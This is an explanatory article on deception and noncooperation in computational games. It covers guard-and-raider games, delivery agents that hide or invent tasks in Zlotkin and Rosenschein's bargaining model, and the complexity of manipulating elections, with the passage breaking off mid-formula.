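# Deception and refusal to cooperate in computational games

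## What counts as deception, refusal and computational difficulty

Software agents bid in auctions, share out deliveries and play games against people and each other. In many of these settings, an agent does better by misleading the others or refusing to do its share. Whether it can do so depends partly on how hard it is to compute a lie that benefits it, and how hard it is for others to detect the lie or design rules under which it does little harm. Researchers who work on deception and refusal in computational games study how difficult these tasks are. Here, a computational game is one that an algorithm receives as input, or one whose players have limited computing power, so that the effort of working out a strategy matters.

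The phrase "computational deception and noncooperation" comes from a set of short articles that Anton Nijholt, a computer scientist at the University of Twente, edited for the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. The six contributions to *Computational Deception and Noncooperation* (2012) cover robots that hide from pursuers, virtual humans that lie in training exercises, feints in rugby, and ways to catch liars from their speech, movements or writing. They barely touch on complexity theory, which measures how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. David Traum's account of virtual characters with a secret comes closest. A scenario's author marks one fact as secret, and the software works out what else the character must not mention, such as any task that has a secret precondition. Eight people judged the same 76 concepts, and the majority agreed with the software on all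 but two. Traum calls his rules heuristics and offers no guarantee that they keep the secret. Complexity theory can address how much computation such a guarantee would require.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wrote for the same collection, uses "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator" as his definition of deception. A slightly wider definition suits games better: deception is behaviour by which one agent causes another to hold or act on a false belief, to the deceiver's benefit. The agents don't have to exchange a message. Noncooperation is refusing to do one's part in an arrangement that would benefit the group, whether or not the agent conceals the refusal.

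### A guard, a raider and two stores

Arkin based one of his models on tree squirrels, which normally patrol their full caches but visit empty ones when a rival is nearby. In a simpler game based on that situation, a guard has two stores of food, with three units in the North store and one in the South. Each night she chooses one store to watch while a raider simultaneously chooses one to visit. He takes all the food in that store if it is unwatched and gets nothing if she is there.

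| | Raider goes North | Raider goes South |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches North | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches South | 3 | 0 |

Each number is the raider's payoff, meaning how much that outcome is worth to him. The guard's payoff is the negative of that number. A game consists only of players, their actions, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what the others do. If the guard watches North, the raider's best response is to go South. If he goes South, hers is to watch South, but then he should go North, and she should watch North again. With any pair of fixed choices, one player would gain by switching, so each does better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If the guard watches North with probability $p$, the raider can expect $3(1-p)$ from going North and $p$ from going South.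 These are equal at $p = 3/4$, where he averages three quarters of a unit either way. At any other $p$, one of his options gives him more than that. Similarly, a raider who goes North with probability $1/4$ averages three quarters of a unit wherever the guard watches. Each mixed strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

### Four ways to deceive, and open refusal

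Suppose now that only the guard knows which store is the full one. Her payoffs are then private information, called her type, and the raider knows only that it is one of two possibilities. If she misreports it by telling him that South is the full store, and he believes her, he will go South one night in four and North the other three. She can then watch North every night, which cuts his average from three quarters of a unit to one quarter. In elections, or in schemes for dividing up work, players report their private information to a procedure that computes an outcome from everyone's answers. The procedure is incentive compatible if no player can gain by misreporting.

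She could also send a misleading signal by saying nothing and fussing around the South store by daylight. Nobody has asked her a question, and no procedure processes an answer. How well the signal works depends on how the raider interprets what he sees.

The raider may instead watch for a week before his only raid. If she stands at South on all seven nights, he will expect her there on the eighth and go North, where she will be waiting. He forecast wrongly from accurate observations. A raider who ignores this evidence and keeps to his one-in-four mixture is immune to the trick and still expects three quarters of a unit. The mixture does not protect him from the lie about which store is full, because he calculated the mixture from the sizes of the stores.

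Two guards keep both stores safe unless one of them works for the raider. In that case, the honest guard has a false belief about what the other wants. If the traitor is at the North door, the honest guard stands at South in good faith and they lose three units. If the second guard instead refuses to turn out and says so, the remaining guard can fall back on her mixed strategy and hold the average loss to three quarters of a unit. The open refusal harms the group but deceives nobody, and the others can adjust to it.

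The line between refusal and deception is not always clear. Some of Traum's characters have three settings. They answer the trainee's questions when compliant, evade sensitive questions when reticent, and lie when adversarial. Evasion is a form of noncooperation, and it becomes deception when not answering leads the questioner to a false conclusion.

### Finding, detecting and resisting

Deception and refusal to cooperate involve three computational tasks. Finding means computing a deceptive or uncooperative strategy that benefits the player who uses it. Detecting means telling from the evidence whether a player used one. Resisting means computing a strategy, or designing a rule, that limits the harm from such strategies.

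In the game of the two stores, all of this can be worked out by hand. A guard who kept to her equilibrium mixture would stand at South seven nights running about once in 16,000 weeks, so the raider has good reason to be suspicious. If she had favoured South only a little, he would have learned almost nothing from watching her for a week. Deception is hard to detect outside games too. Hayley Hung, writing on lie detection in Nijholt's collection, points out that the stress of an interrogation can make a truthful person behave as nervously as a liar, and that no set of cues works for everybody.

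Larger games have too many strategies for even a computer to check, and this difficulty can help or hurt honest players, depending on which problem is hard. If nobody can find a profitable lie in reasonable time, honest players have some protection without any change to the rules. Liars are protected instead when detecting lies takes too long. A rule that resists every lie may also exist in theory but take too long to compute, in which case it protects no one.

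### P, NP and the classes above them

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow writes that no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Finding a useful lie is often a similar problem. Checking that a proposed lie benefits the liar can be quick, but there may be too many possible lies to try them all.

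An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by giving a reduction, which is a fast way to translate instances of a known NP-hard problem into instances of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then give fast algorithms for the known one and for every problem in NP.

The class coNP is like NP, except that the checkable evidence is for no answers. Whether an election is safe from every lie is a coNP question when a single profitable lie, once found, is enough to show that the answer is no. Confirming a yes seems to require going through all the lies. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP and coNP, contains questions with two layers, such as whether there is a plan that works against every reply. Even someone who has the right plan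 may be unable to recognise it, because checking it means going through the replies.

A deceiver might settle for a lie that is nearly the best, and hardness of approximation concerns whether such a lie is also hard to find. The usual proof creates a gap, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes. For example, a reduction might turn every yes-instance of an NP-hard problem into a game where the best lie earns at least 100, and every no-instance into a game where it earns at most 50. An algorithm that always found a lie worth more than half the best one could tell the two kinds of game apart, and so solve the original problem.

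These hardness results offer protection only if P and NP differ. If P equals NP, every problem in NP, in coNP and on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open at the start of December 2026. Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Hardness of this kind also concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast algorithm that is right on every instance, but typical instances may still be easy. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observes that good tools now solve, or closely approximate, many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP). A liar only has to find one reasonably good lie in the game at hand, so a designer who relies on hardness to keep people honest needs nearly every game to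 be hard, which a worst-case theorem does not guarantee.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some theorems about games assume more than P ≠ NP. They rely on a hypothesis about one problem, 3-SAT. An instance has $n$ switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, for example "4 off, 7 on, 9 on", and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if it gets at least one of those positions right. The problem is to decide whether some setting obeys every rule. Trying all the settings takes $2^n$ attempts, about $10^{30}$ for a hundred switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. Under a stronger version, SETH, the saving over trying every setting shrinks to nothing as rules are allowed to name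 more switches. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed SETH among the assumptions he thought nobody was likely to disprove soon.

Both fell in October 2026. OpenAI's AI produced an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial factor times

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

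Theorists write this more loosely as $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ can work. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

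Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method with a toy case in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The case has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one cannot count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, $(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3. At $T=1$ that rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into independent pieces and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. As $T$ varies, the total follows the line $5-2T$, so its value and slope at $T=1$ are enough to recover the true count, five, at $T=0$. In a large puzzle the line becomes a high-degree polynomial, and determining it requires information at several values of $T$. The hard part is computing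 the slopes and higher rates of change at those values, because the puzzle no longer splits once $T$ changes even slightly.

NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results still stand, because they need only that P differs from NP, and the new running time is far from polynomial. Hardness of approximation results also stand if they rest on a polynomial-time reduction from an NP-hard problem. Theorems lose their support if they used ETH or SETH to show how slow an algorithm must be, or to rule out approximations that weaker assumptions could not. One of these theorems concerns signallers who announce one rule and follow another. Such conclusions are open again, though Fortnow stresses that this does not make them false.

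Many of them may survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict it, since their exponent eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every fixed $c < 1$. Under this hypothesis, a reduction that once ruled out $2^{o(n)}$ time for a problem typically rules out $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, though distinctions that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent disappear. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) acknowledges that theorists have yet to agree that the hypothesis is a reasonable assumption.

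*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) uses PPAD-ETH, a hypothesis similar to ETH but about a path-following problem, to derive a lower bound on the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium. The paper's version of the hypothesis already allows for an exponent smaller by logarithmic factors. The new algorithms save no more than that, so their running time does not contradict it.

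None of this makes a real puzzle easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate the size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. That size is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses for the version with the best bound, and $2^{10^{10}}$ variables for the version in the main text. The algorithm therefore searches exhaustively on every input that a computer could store. Anthropic's algorithm has a lower threshold, but it is still out of reach. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, tightened the algorithm and found that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, it could overtake the best known counting methods at about $2^{420}$ clauses. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*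 (2026), judges that the new method will never beat ordinary solvers, so an agent that turns its search for a lie into a 3-SAT problem is still better off with an ordinary solver.

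## Delivery agents that lie about their tasks

Agents that divide deliveries among themselves can find a lie that benefits them with almost no searching. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) begins with two postmen who can swap letters before they set out. Over the next seven years, the two computer scientists worked out when such agents gain by lying about their deliveries. They imagined rival companies that agree on bargaining rules but each build their own agents. No company can force another to build an honest agent, so the rules have to make honesty benefit the agent.

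### Letters, rounds and deals

Two postmen, Ada and Ben, each have a bag of letters at the post office and must deliver them all, then walk back. Letters weigh nothing, so the effort of delivering a set of them is measured by the length of the shortest round trip that passes every address. If both have a letter for the same street, one of them can take both letters and spare the other the trip.

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gave the general definition of a task oriented domain, which consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function $c$ that gives the cost to one agent of doing any finite set of tasks. The empty set costs zero, and adding tasks to a set never lowers its cost. Every agent can do its own tasks alone, and agents do not interfere with one another.

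Let $T_1$ be Ada's tasks and $T_2$ Ben's. A deal is a new division of all the tasks, with $D_1$ for Ada and $D_2$ for Ben. Each agent's utility is the walking it saves, $c(T_i)-c(D_i)$. If they fail to agree, each does its own tasks and saves nothing, so neither accepts a deal that gives it negative utility. Among the remaining deals, the rule picks the one with the largest product of the two utilities. It breaks ties by the larger total utility and then at random. For a fixed total, the product is largest when both save the same amount.

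The agents can reach this deal through a series of offers. At each step, each agent calculates the ratio of what it would lose by accepting the other's latest offer to what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller ratio concedes.

All this assumes that each postman knows the other's letters. If neither does, they first announce their letters simultaneously, then bargain as if both announcements were true. Either can therefore lie about its letters, much as an attacker can misreport its payoffs in games about guarding targets.

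### Hiding a letter

Suppose the town is a circular road with eight stops, a to h, one unit apart, and the post office is at a. Ada has letters for b, one unit away, and f, three units away in the other direction. Ben has a single letter for e, directly opposite the post office. Each would walk 8 units alone, and one postman could deliver all three letters in the same distance.

The postman who carries the letter for e walks 8 units and saves nothing, so the product of the two postmen's savings is zero in every deal. They therefore choose the deal with the largest total savings, in which one postman walks the whole loop and the other stays behind. They toss a coin to decide who goes, so honest postmen each save 4 units on average.

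Now suppose Ada keeps quiet about b. She appears to need to walk only 6 units to reach f and return, so she can't be expected to accept a deal in which she walks 8. Ben has to go to e anyway and can take her letter for f without walking any farther. That is the only acceptable deal that wastes nothing. Ada then secretly walks the 2 units to b and back, saving 6 units instead of 4, while Ben saves nothing.

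In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin explain that the lie works because a few letters can be divided in only a few ways, so one false announcement can rule out every deal except the one the liar wants. Their remedy is to let agents bargain over probabilities. In a mixed deal, Ada does $D_1$ and Ben does $D_2$ with probability $p$, and otherwise they swap. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one agent does everything and the other does nothing. Deals without a probability are called pure deals.

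With an all-or-nothing deal, Ada's lie about b gives her a 3/8 chance of walking the loop, which makes both postmen appear to save 3 units. But if she avoids the loop, she still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. On average she walks $\frac38\times 8+\frac58\times 2=4\frac14$ units and saves $3\frac34$, slightly less than if she had told the truth.

### Phantoms, decoys and asking for the parcel

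Ada can also invent work. Suppose that she and Ben both have letters for a house 1 unit east of the post office and another 2 units west. If they are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes which way, and each saves 3 units on average. Suppose Ada instead claims to have another letter, for a house 3 units beyond the eastern one. Ben would have to walk at least 8 units to deliver it, more than the 6 he would walk alone, so Ada gets the eastern side. She walks only to the nearer house and back, which saves her 4 units. The extra letter is a phantom task, one that doesn't exist and that she can't produce.

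Ben never finds out about the lie, because the deal leaves the phantom letter with Ada and he can't check whether she delivered it. Under an all-or-nothing deal, Ada has a 3/4 chance of making all the deliveries and Ben a 1/4 chance. If Ben has to make them, he will ask her for the letter. The lie would hurt Ada even if he never asked, because it lowers her average saving to 1.5 units.

A decoy task is also false, but the liar can create it on demand. In the lecture's example, a postman who has to hand over an imaginary letter writes a prize-draw circular and hands that over. Ben can check that the letter exists, but not whether Ada had it before the bargaining began. This check doesn't expose hidden letters either, because nobody asks for a letter that isn't on the list. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed in 1989 that false information can be discovered only during the negotiation, so in their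 model nobody discovers Ada's hidden delivery afterwards.

In the 1996 paper's decoy example, a ring of seven streets, each one unit long, joins the post office a to stops b, c, d, e, f and g. Two more streets form a short cut from a through h to d. Ada has letters for d, e, f and g, and her round trip, returning through h, is 6 units. Ben has letters for b and c, and his round trip is 4 units. One postman could deliver all the letters by walking the ring, which is 7 units.

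Ada announces a decoy for h. She passes h anyway, so her own cost is still 6. But a postman with everyone's letters would have to walk the ring and then make a detour of 2 units to h, for a total of 9. If that job falls to Ada, she skips the detour. With all-or-nothing deals, the lie has these effects:

| | Ada is honest | Ada adds a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent cost of delivering everything | 7 | 9 |
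| Ada's chance of having to do it | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Ada's average saving | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| Ben's average saving | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Ben loses one unit, and Ada gains less than a quarter of a unit. The difference is the average time Ben spends walking to h with a worthless letter.

If Ada couldn't write the letter for h, Ben would catch her with probability 7/18. A fine of more than 4/7 of a unit would then cancel her expected gain, if the rest of the deal still held. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered an infinite fine, which deters a liar whenever there is any chance of exposure. No fine would deter Ada from using a decoy, because Ben would never have proof of the lie.

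### Which lies can pay

Whether a lie can pay depends on how costs combine. A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

$$c(X\cup Y)\le c(X)+c(Y).$$

Delivery rounds have this property because a postman can always walk one round after the other. They lose it if postmen don't have to return to the post office. Suppose two houses are on opposite sides of the post office, each one unit away. A postman who doesn't have to return walks 1 unit to deliver to either house alone, but 3 units to deliver to both.

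A domain is concave if extra tasks $Z$ never add more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. For every $X$ contained in $Y$,

$$c(Y\cup Z)-c(Y)\le c(X\cup Z)-c(X).$$

The map with the short cut fails this test because h adds 2 units to the combined round but nothing to Ada's. Maps without loops pass the test. Database queries, where agents save work by sharing the results of common subqueries, also pass.

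In a modular domain, only the overlap between the two sets matters:

$$c(X\cup Y)=c(X)+c(Y)-c(X\cap Y).$$

Sending faxes is a modular domain when the only cost is a fixed charge for connecting to each number. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out the following table for two agents. "Can pay" means that the lie is profitable in at least one case of that kind, and "never pays" means that it is profitable in none.

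| Domain | Deals | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays with a large enough fine | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays with a large enough fine | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
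| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Hiding a task can benefit an agent under mixed deals, even in a modular domain. Suppose six houses, a to f, each stand one unit from the post office on separate roads. Ada has letters for every house except b, and Ben for every house except f. If both are honest, each saves 4 units. If Ada hides her letter for a, where Ben also has one, the rule may give her a 3/4 chance of delivering to a and f while Ben takes the other four houses. She then usually visits a anyway, and saves 4.5 units on average. With an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie would save her only 3.83 units on average.

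All-or-nothing deals save at least as much distance as other deals, because in a subadditive domain one combined round is never longer than two separate ones. They can take more time, though. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that if both postmen had to wait until every letter was delivered, they might prefer to split the work, and the set of acceptable deals would change completely.

### Why concavity defeats decoys

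With all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain, the rule gives each agent half of the total saving:

$$\tfrac12\left[c(T_1)+c(T_2)-c(T_1\cup T_2)\right].$$

If Ada adds decoys, the apparent costs of her own round and the combined round may rise. In a concave domain, the combined cost rises by no more than her own, so Ben's share of the saving can't fall. His saving is real, because he carries out whatever tasks he receives. The genuine letters still cost at least $c(T_1\cup T_2)$ to deliver, so the lie can't increase the true total saving. Since Ben gets at least as much as before, Ada can't get more. A phantom doesn't help her either, because it is a decoy that she can't produce.

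Hiding tasks fails for another reason, which applies in every subadditive domain. It can lower Ada's chance of having to do everything, but she still has to do the hidden tasks when she wins the draw. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that this extra work always at least cancels her gain. They also prove that no combination of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks is profitable in concave domains.

Without concavity, decoys can raise the combined cost without raising Ada's own. Her chance of having to do everything is

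$$p=\frac12+\frac{c(T_1)-c(T_2)}{2\,c(T_1\cup T_2)}.$$

If Ada's round is longer than Ben's, $p$ is above one half, and a longer combined round pulls it down towards one half. She should therefore invent letters for addresses she already passes. The lie may help her and can never hurt her, even if she doesn't know where Ben is going. It can only hurt a postman with the shorter round, because it pushes $p$ up towards one half.

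### How much computation the lie takes

Finding the shortest round through a set of addresses is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Even honest agents have to solve it to bargain. Pure deals require more work because two agents can divide $m$ letters for different addresses in $2^m$ ways, each with two rounds to measure. An all-or-nothing deal requires only the lengths of Ada's round, Ben's round and the combined round.

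Zlotkin and Rosenschein remark in a footnote that telling the truth takes less computation than any other strategy. The lie on the circular road fits this, because Ada has to know Ben's letter and work out which deal each false announcement would lead to. The decoy recipe, however, takes almost no extra computation, because she already has her own route and needs only to know that it is longer than Ben's. The difficulty of computing routes therefore does little to protect Ben.

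More computing power wouldn't help Ben detect the lie either, because a postman with a genuine letter for h would make the same announcement as Ada.

The rules are easier to design for a map without loops. There, the length of a round is twice the total length of the streets it uses, which is quick to compute, and all-or-nothing deals make every lie unprofitable. On a general map, the lengths are hard to compute and an agent can gain by inventing decoys. Agents might use quick approximations instead, but the theorems would then hold only if the approximate lengths had the same properties as the exact ones. A heuristic that sometimes finds a longer route for fewer letters would break the theorems' basic assumption about lengths.

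### Three or more agents

*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* (Yagodnick and Rosenschein, 1998) extends the analysis to any number of agents, and the table stays the same. With all-or-nothing deals, the rule still divides the total saving equally, and the decoy recipe works for any agent whose own cost is above the average of the others' costs. In the paper's version of the map with the short cut, a third postman, Cal, takes over the letters for f and g. Ada's round still costs 6, while Ben's and Cal's cost 4 each. A decoy for h raises Ada's average saving from 2.33 units to 2.63.

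A larger group also gives agents a reason to openly refuse to cooperate. Suppose Ada and Ben each have letters for the same two houses, a round of 8 units, while Cal has one letter in another direction, a round of 6. If all three work together, they save 8 units, all because Ada's and Ben's rounds overlap. Dividing the saving equally gives each postman $2\frac23$, so Ada and Ben get $5\frac13$ between them, but they keep all 8 if they leave Cal out.

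Yagodnick and Rosenschein therefore also studied a rule based on the Shapley value. Under this rule, each agent's expected cost is the average amount it adds to the group's cost when agents join one at a time in random order. In concave domains, no subgroup can gain by leaving. In other subadditive domains, there may be no way to divide the cost that keeps everyone in. In their example, any two of three postmen can save 3 units together, but all three can save only 4. The three would need to save at least 4.5 for no pair to gain by leaving.

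Computing the Shapley value directly requires measuring a round for every possible subgroup of agents, and the number of subgroups doubles with each new agent. The agents can avoid this by drawing one random order and giving each agent the saving it brings when it joins, which on average equals its Shapley value. They can use encrypted messages to draw the order jointly, so that nobody can rig it.

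Under the Shapley rule, decoys still can't benefit an agent in concave domains but can in other subadditive ones, and the simple recipe is no longer safe when there are more than two agents. On the map with the short cut, an honest Ada walks 2.83 units on average. One decoy, for h, reduces this to 2.72, but a second, for f, raises it to 2.98, even though she passes both addresses anyway. The effect of a decoy now depends on how much it adds to the rounds of different subgroups, so Yagodnick and Rosenschein's condition for a safe decoy involves the lengths of all those rounds. To check it, Ada would need to know much more about the other postmen's letters.

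## Insincere votes and the search for who cast them

Zlotkin and Rosenschein found bargaining rules that leave delivery agents with nothing to gain from lying, at least on maps without loops. Most elections have no such rule. Suppose two voters are choosing between three candidates, a, b and c. Each voter submits a ranking, and the Borda rule gives 2 points to the candidate in first place, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 submits a, b, c. Voter 2's true ranking is b, a, c. If she submits it, a and b tie on 3 points and a wins. If she submits b, c, a instead, b wins with 3 points, while a has 2 and c has 1.

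### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule has situations like this one. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner. If at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result, then for some set of true rankings, a voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. When there are only two candidates, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote.

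The theorem guarantees only one such situation, but there can be many. In the election above, each voter has six possible rankings, and in 14 of the 36 combinations one of the voters can gain by lying.

A designer who knows something about the voters' preferences can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose colleagues vote on the office temperature, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal. If the rule picks the median of the reported ideals, someone who wants a warmer office can't get one by exaggerating, because their ideal is already above the median and reporting a higher one doesn't move it. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, object that the designer must know in advance that preferences take this form, which is often impractical.

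### Hardness as protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that even when a profitable lie exists, voters may stay honest if finding it takes too long. They wanted voting rules to be "easy to use but hard to abuse", and compared them to ciphers, which should be easy to read with the key and hard to read without it.

Some voting rules are also hard to use. It is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won under an election scheme that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed. Bartholdi remarks on Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could work out that they had won.

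The manipulation problem is to decide whether one voter, the manipulator, can submit a ranking that makes a given candidate, p, win, given the list of candidates and every other voter's ranking. In the coalition version, several manipulators coordinate their rankings. Bartholdi and colleagues thought it safest to assume that a manipulator knows how everyone else will vote, though real voters seldom do.

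For many rules, a single manipulator can solve the problem with a greedy procedure. She puts p first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can take it without beating p. If no candidate fits a place, p can't win. In the example, voter 2 puts b first, which brings b to 3 points. Candidate a can't go second, because a would also have 3 points and would win the tie. Candidate c can, which leaves a last, so her insincere vote is b, c, a. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure works for Borda, for plurality (where the candidate with the most first places wins) and for maximin, which judges each candidate by their worst result in head-to-head contests.

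The procedure fails for second-order Copeland, a rule close to one that chess federations use to break ties. A candidate's basic score is the number of rivals it beats head to head. If several candidates tie, the rule compares the total basic scores of the rivals each one beats. A vote that helps one candidate win a contest therefore also helps everyone who beats that candidate.

Bartholdi and colleagues used this side effect to build a 3-SAT puzzle into an election. Each switch in the puzzle becomes two candidates, "on" and "off", who are tied head-to-head until the manipulator's ranking breaks the tie. Each condition becomes a candidate who has beaten the three switch candidates it names and is three points behind p in the tie-break. This candidate catches up with p only if all three win their head-to-head contests. To elect p outright, the manipulator must make at least one of the three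 switch candidates lose for every condition. The loser in each pair represents the switch's position, so she can do this exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies the whole puzzle. Manipulating second-order Copeland is therefore NP-complete, even when only one voter manipulates.

### Single transferable vote and Borda

Under single transferable vote (STV), each ballot counts for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of those ballots passes to the next remaining candidate it ranks.

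Suppose five voters rank a first, four submit b, a, c, and four submit c, b, a. A fourteenth voter prefers a, then b, then c. If she votes honestly, a has six votes, and b and c have four each. If the tie-breaking rule drops c, c's four ballots go to b, who wins by eight to six. If she instead puts c, her least favourite, first, b has the fewest votes and drops out. b's four ballots then go to her favourite, a, who wins by nine to five.

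With many candidates, a manipulator may have to plan a long series of eliminations. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-complete for one voter if the number of candidates is unlimited. This made STV an attractive rule because it is already used to elect the Irish president and the Australian House of Representatives, as Walsh (2010) notes in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*.

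The greedy procedure makes Borda easy for one voter to manipulate, but Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the problem is NP-hard for two. In their result, all votes count equally. A proof in Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, uses a case with weighted votes that shows more simply why coordination is difficult.

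There are three candidates, p, a and b. Each manipulator has a whole number, these numbers add up to $2K$, and each manipulator's vote has six times the weight of its number. If they all put p first, p gets $24K$ points. The honest voters have already given a and b $18K-3$ points each and p none. The manipulators must also give out $12K$ points for second place, and p doesn't win if either rival gets more than $6K$ of them. So the manipulators have to split into two groups whose numbers each add up to $K$, with one group putting a second and the other b. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly like this is a well-known NP-complete problem.

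When votes have equal weight, manipulating a Borda election is hard only with many candidates, but a few voters are enough. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) considers two manipulators and two honest voters, one of whom has a vote of weight $w$, and reports that the problem is in P if $w$ is at most 1 and NP-complete for any larger fraction or whole number.

### How often a lie works

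Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged in 1989 that their theorem shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and that a good heuristic would weaken their proposal. They added that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is similarly limited because it doesn't show how many elections are open to manipulation. Later work has addressed both points.

Procaccia and Rosenschein studied coalitions with weighted votes, under rules such as Borda, with a fixed number of candidates. In their heuristic, the manipulators vote one after another. Each puts p first and orders the rest from the lowest current score to the highest, to keep any one rival from getting too far ahead. Any manipulation the heuristic finds is real, because it produces the actual ballots, but it can miss one. They drew the manipulators' weights and the rivals' starting scores at random, within a range where the result is in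 doubt, and proved that the chance of a wrong answer falls at least as fast as one over the coalition's size. The hard cases need a very precise split, like the one into two groups of exactly $K$, and random weights rarely produce them.

Procaccia and Rosenschein call a distribution that concentrates on hard elections a junta distribution. They hoped that a heuristic that succeeds on a junta distribution would succeed on any reasonable one, but they did not prove this. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, gave a reason to doubt it. Three of the five conditions that define a junta distribution for coalitions apply to problems of any kind. Using only those three, they built a distribution for the satisfiability problem on which a fast algorithm is nearly always right, although few theorists believe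 that satisfiability is easy under every natural distribution. The other two conditions are specific to voting, so this doesn't refute Procaccia and Rosenschein's theorem, but it does make the theorem weaker evidence about elections drawn from other distributions.

Procaccia and Rosenschein also tested their heuristic on honest votes drawn uniformly at random. With $N$ honest voters, a coalition much smaller than $\sqrt N$ almost never affects the result, and the heuristic almost always works for a coalition much larger than $\sqrt N$. They left open what happens at sizes in between.

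Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked what happens if a single voter lies without any plan. All rankings are equally likely, and one randomly chosen voter replaces her true ranking with a random one. For three candidates and $n$ voters, they proved that she gains with probability at least

$$C\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n},$$

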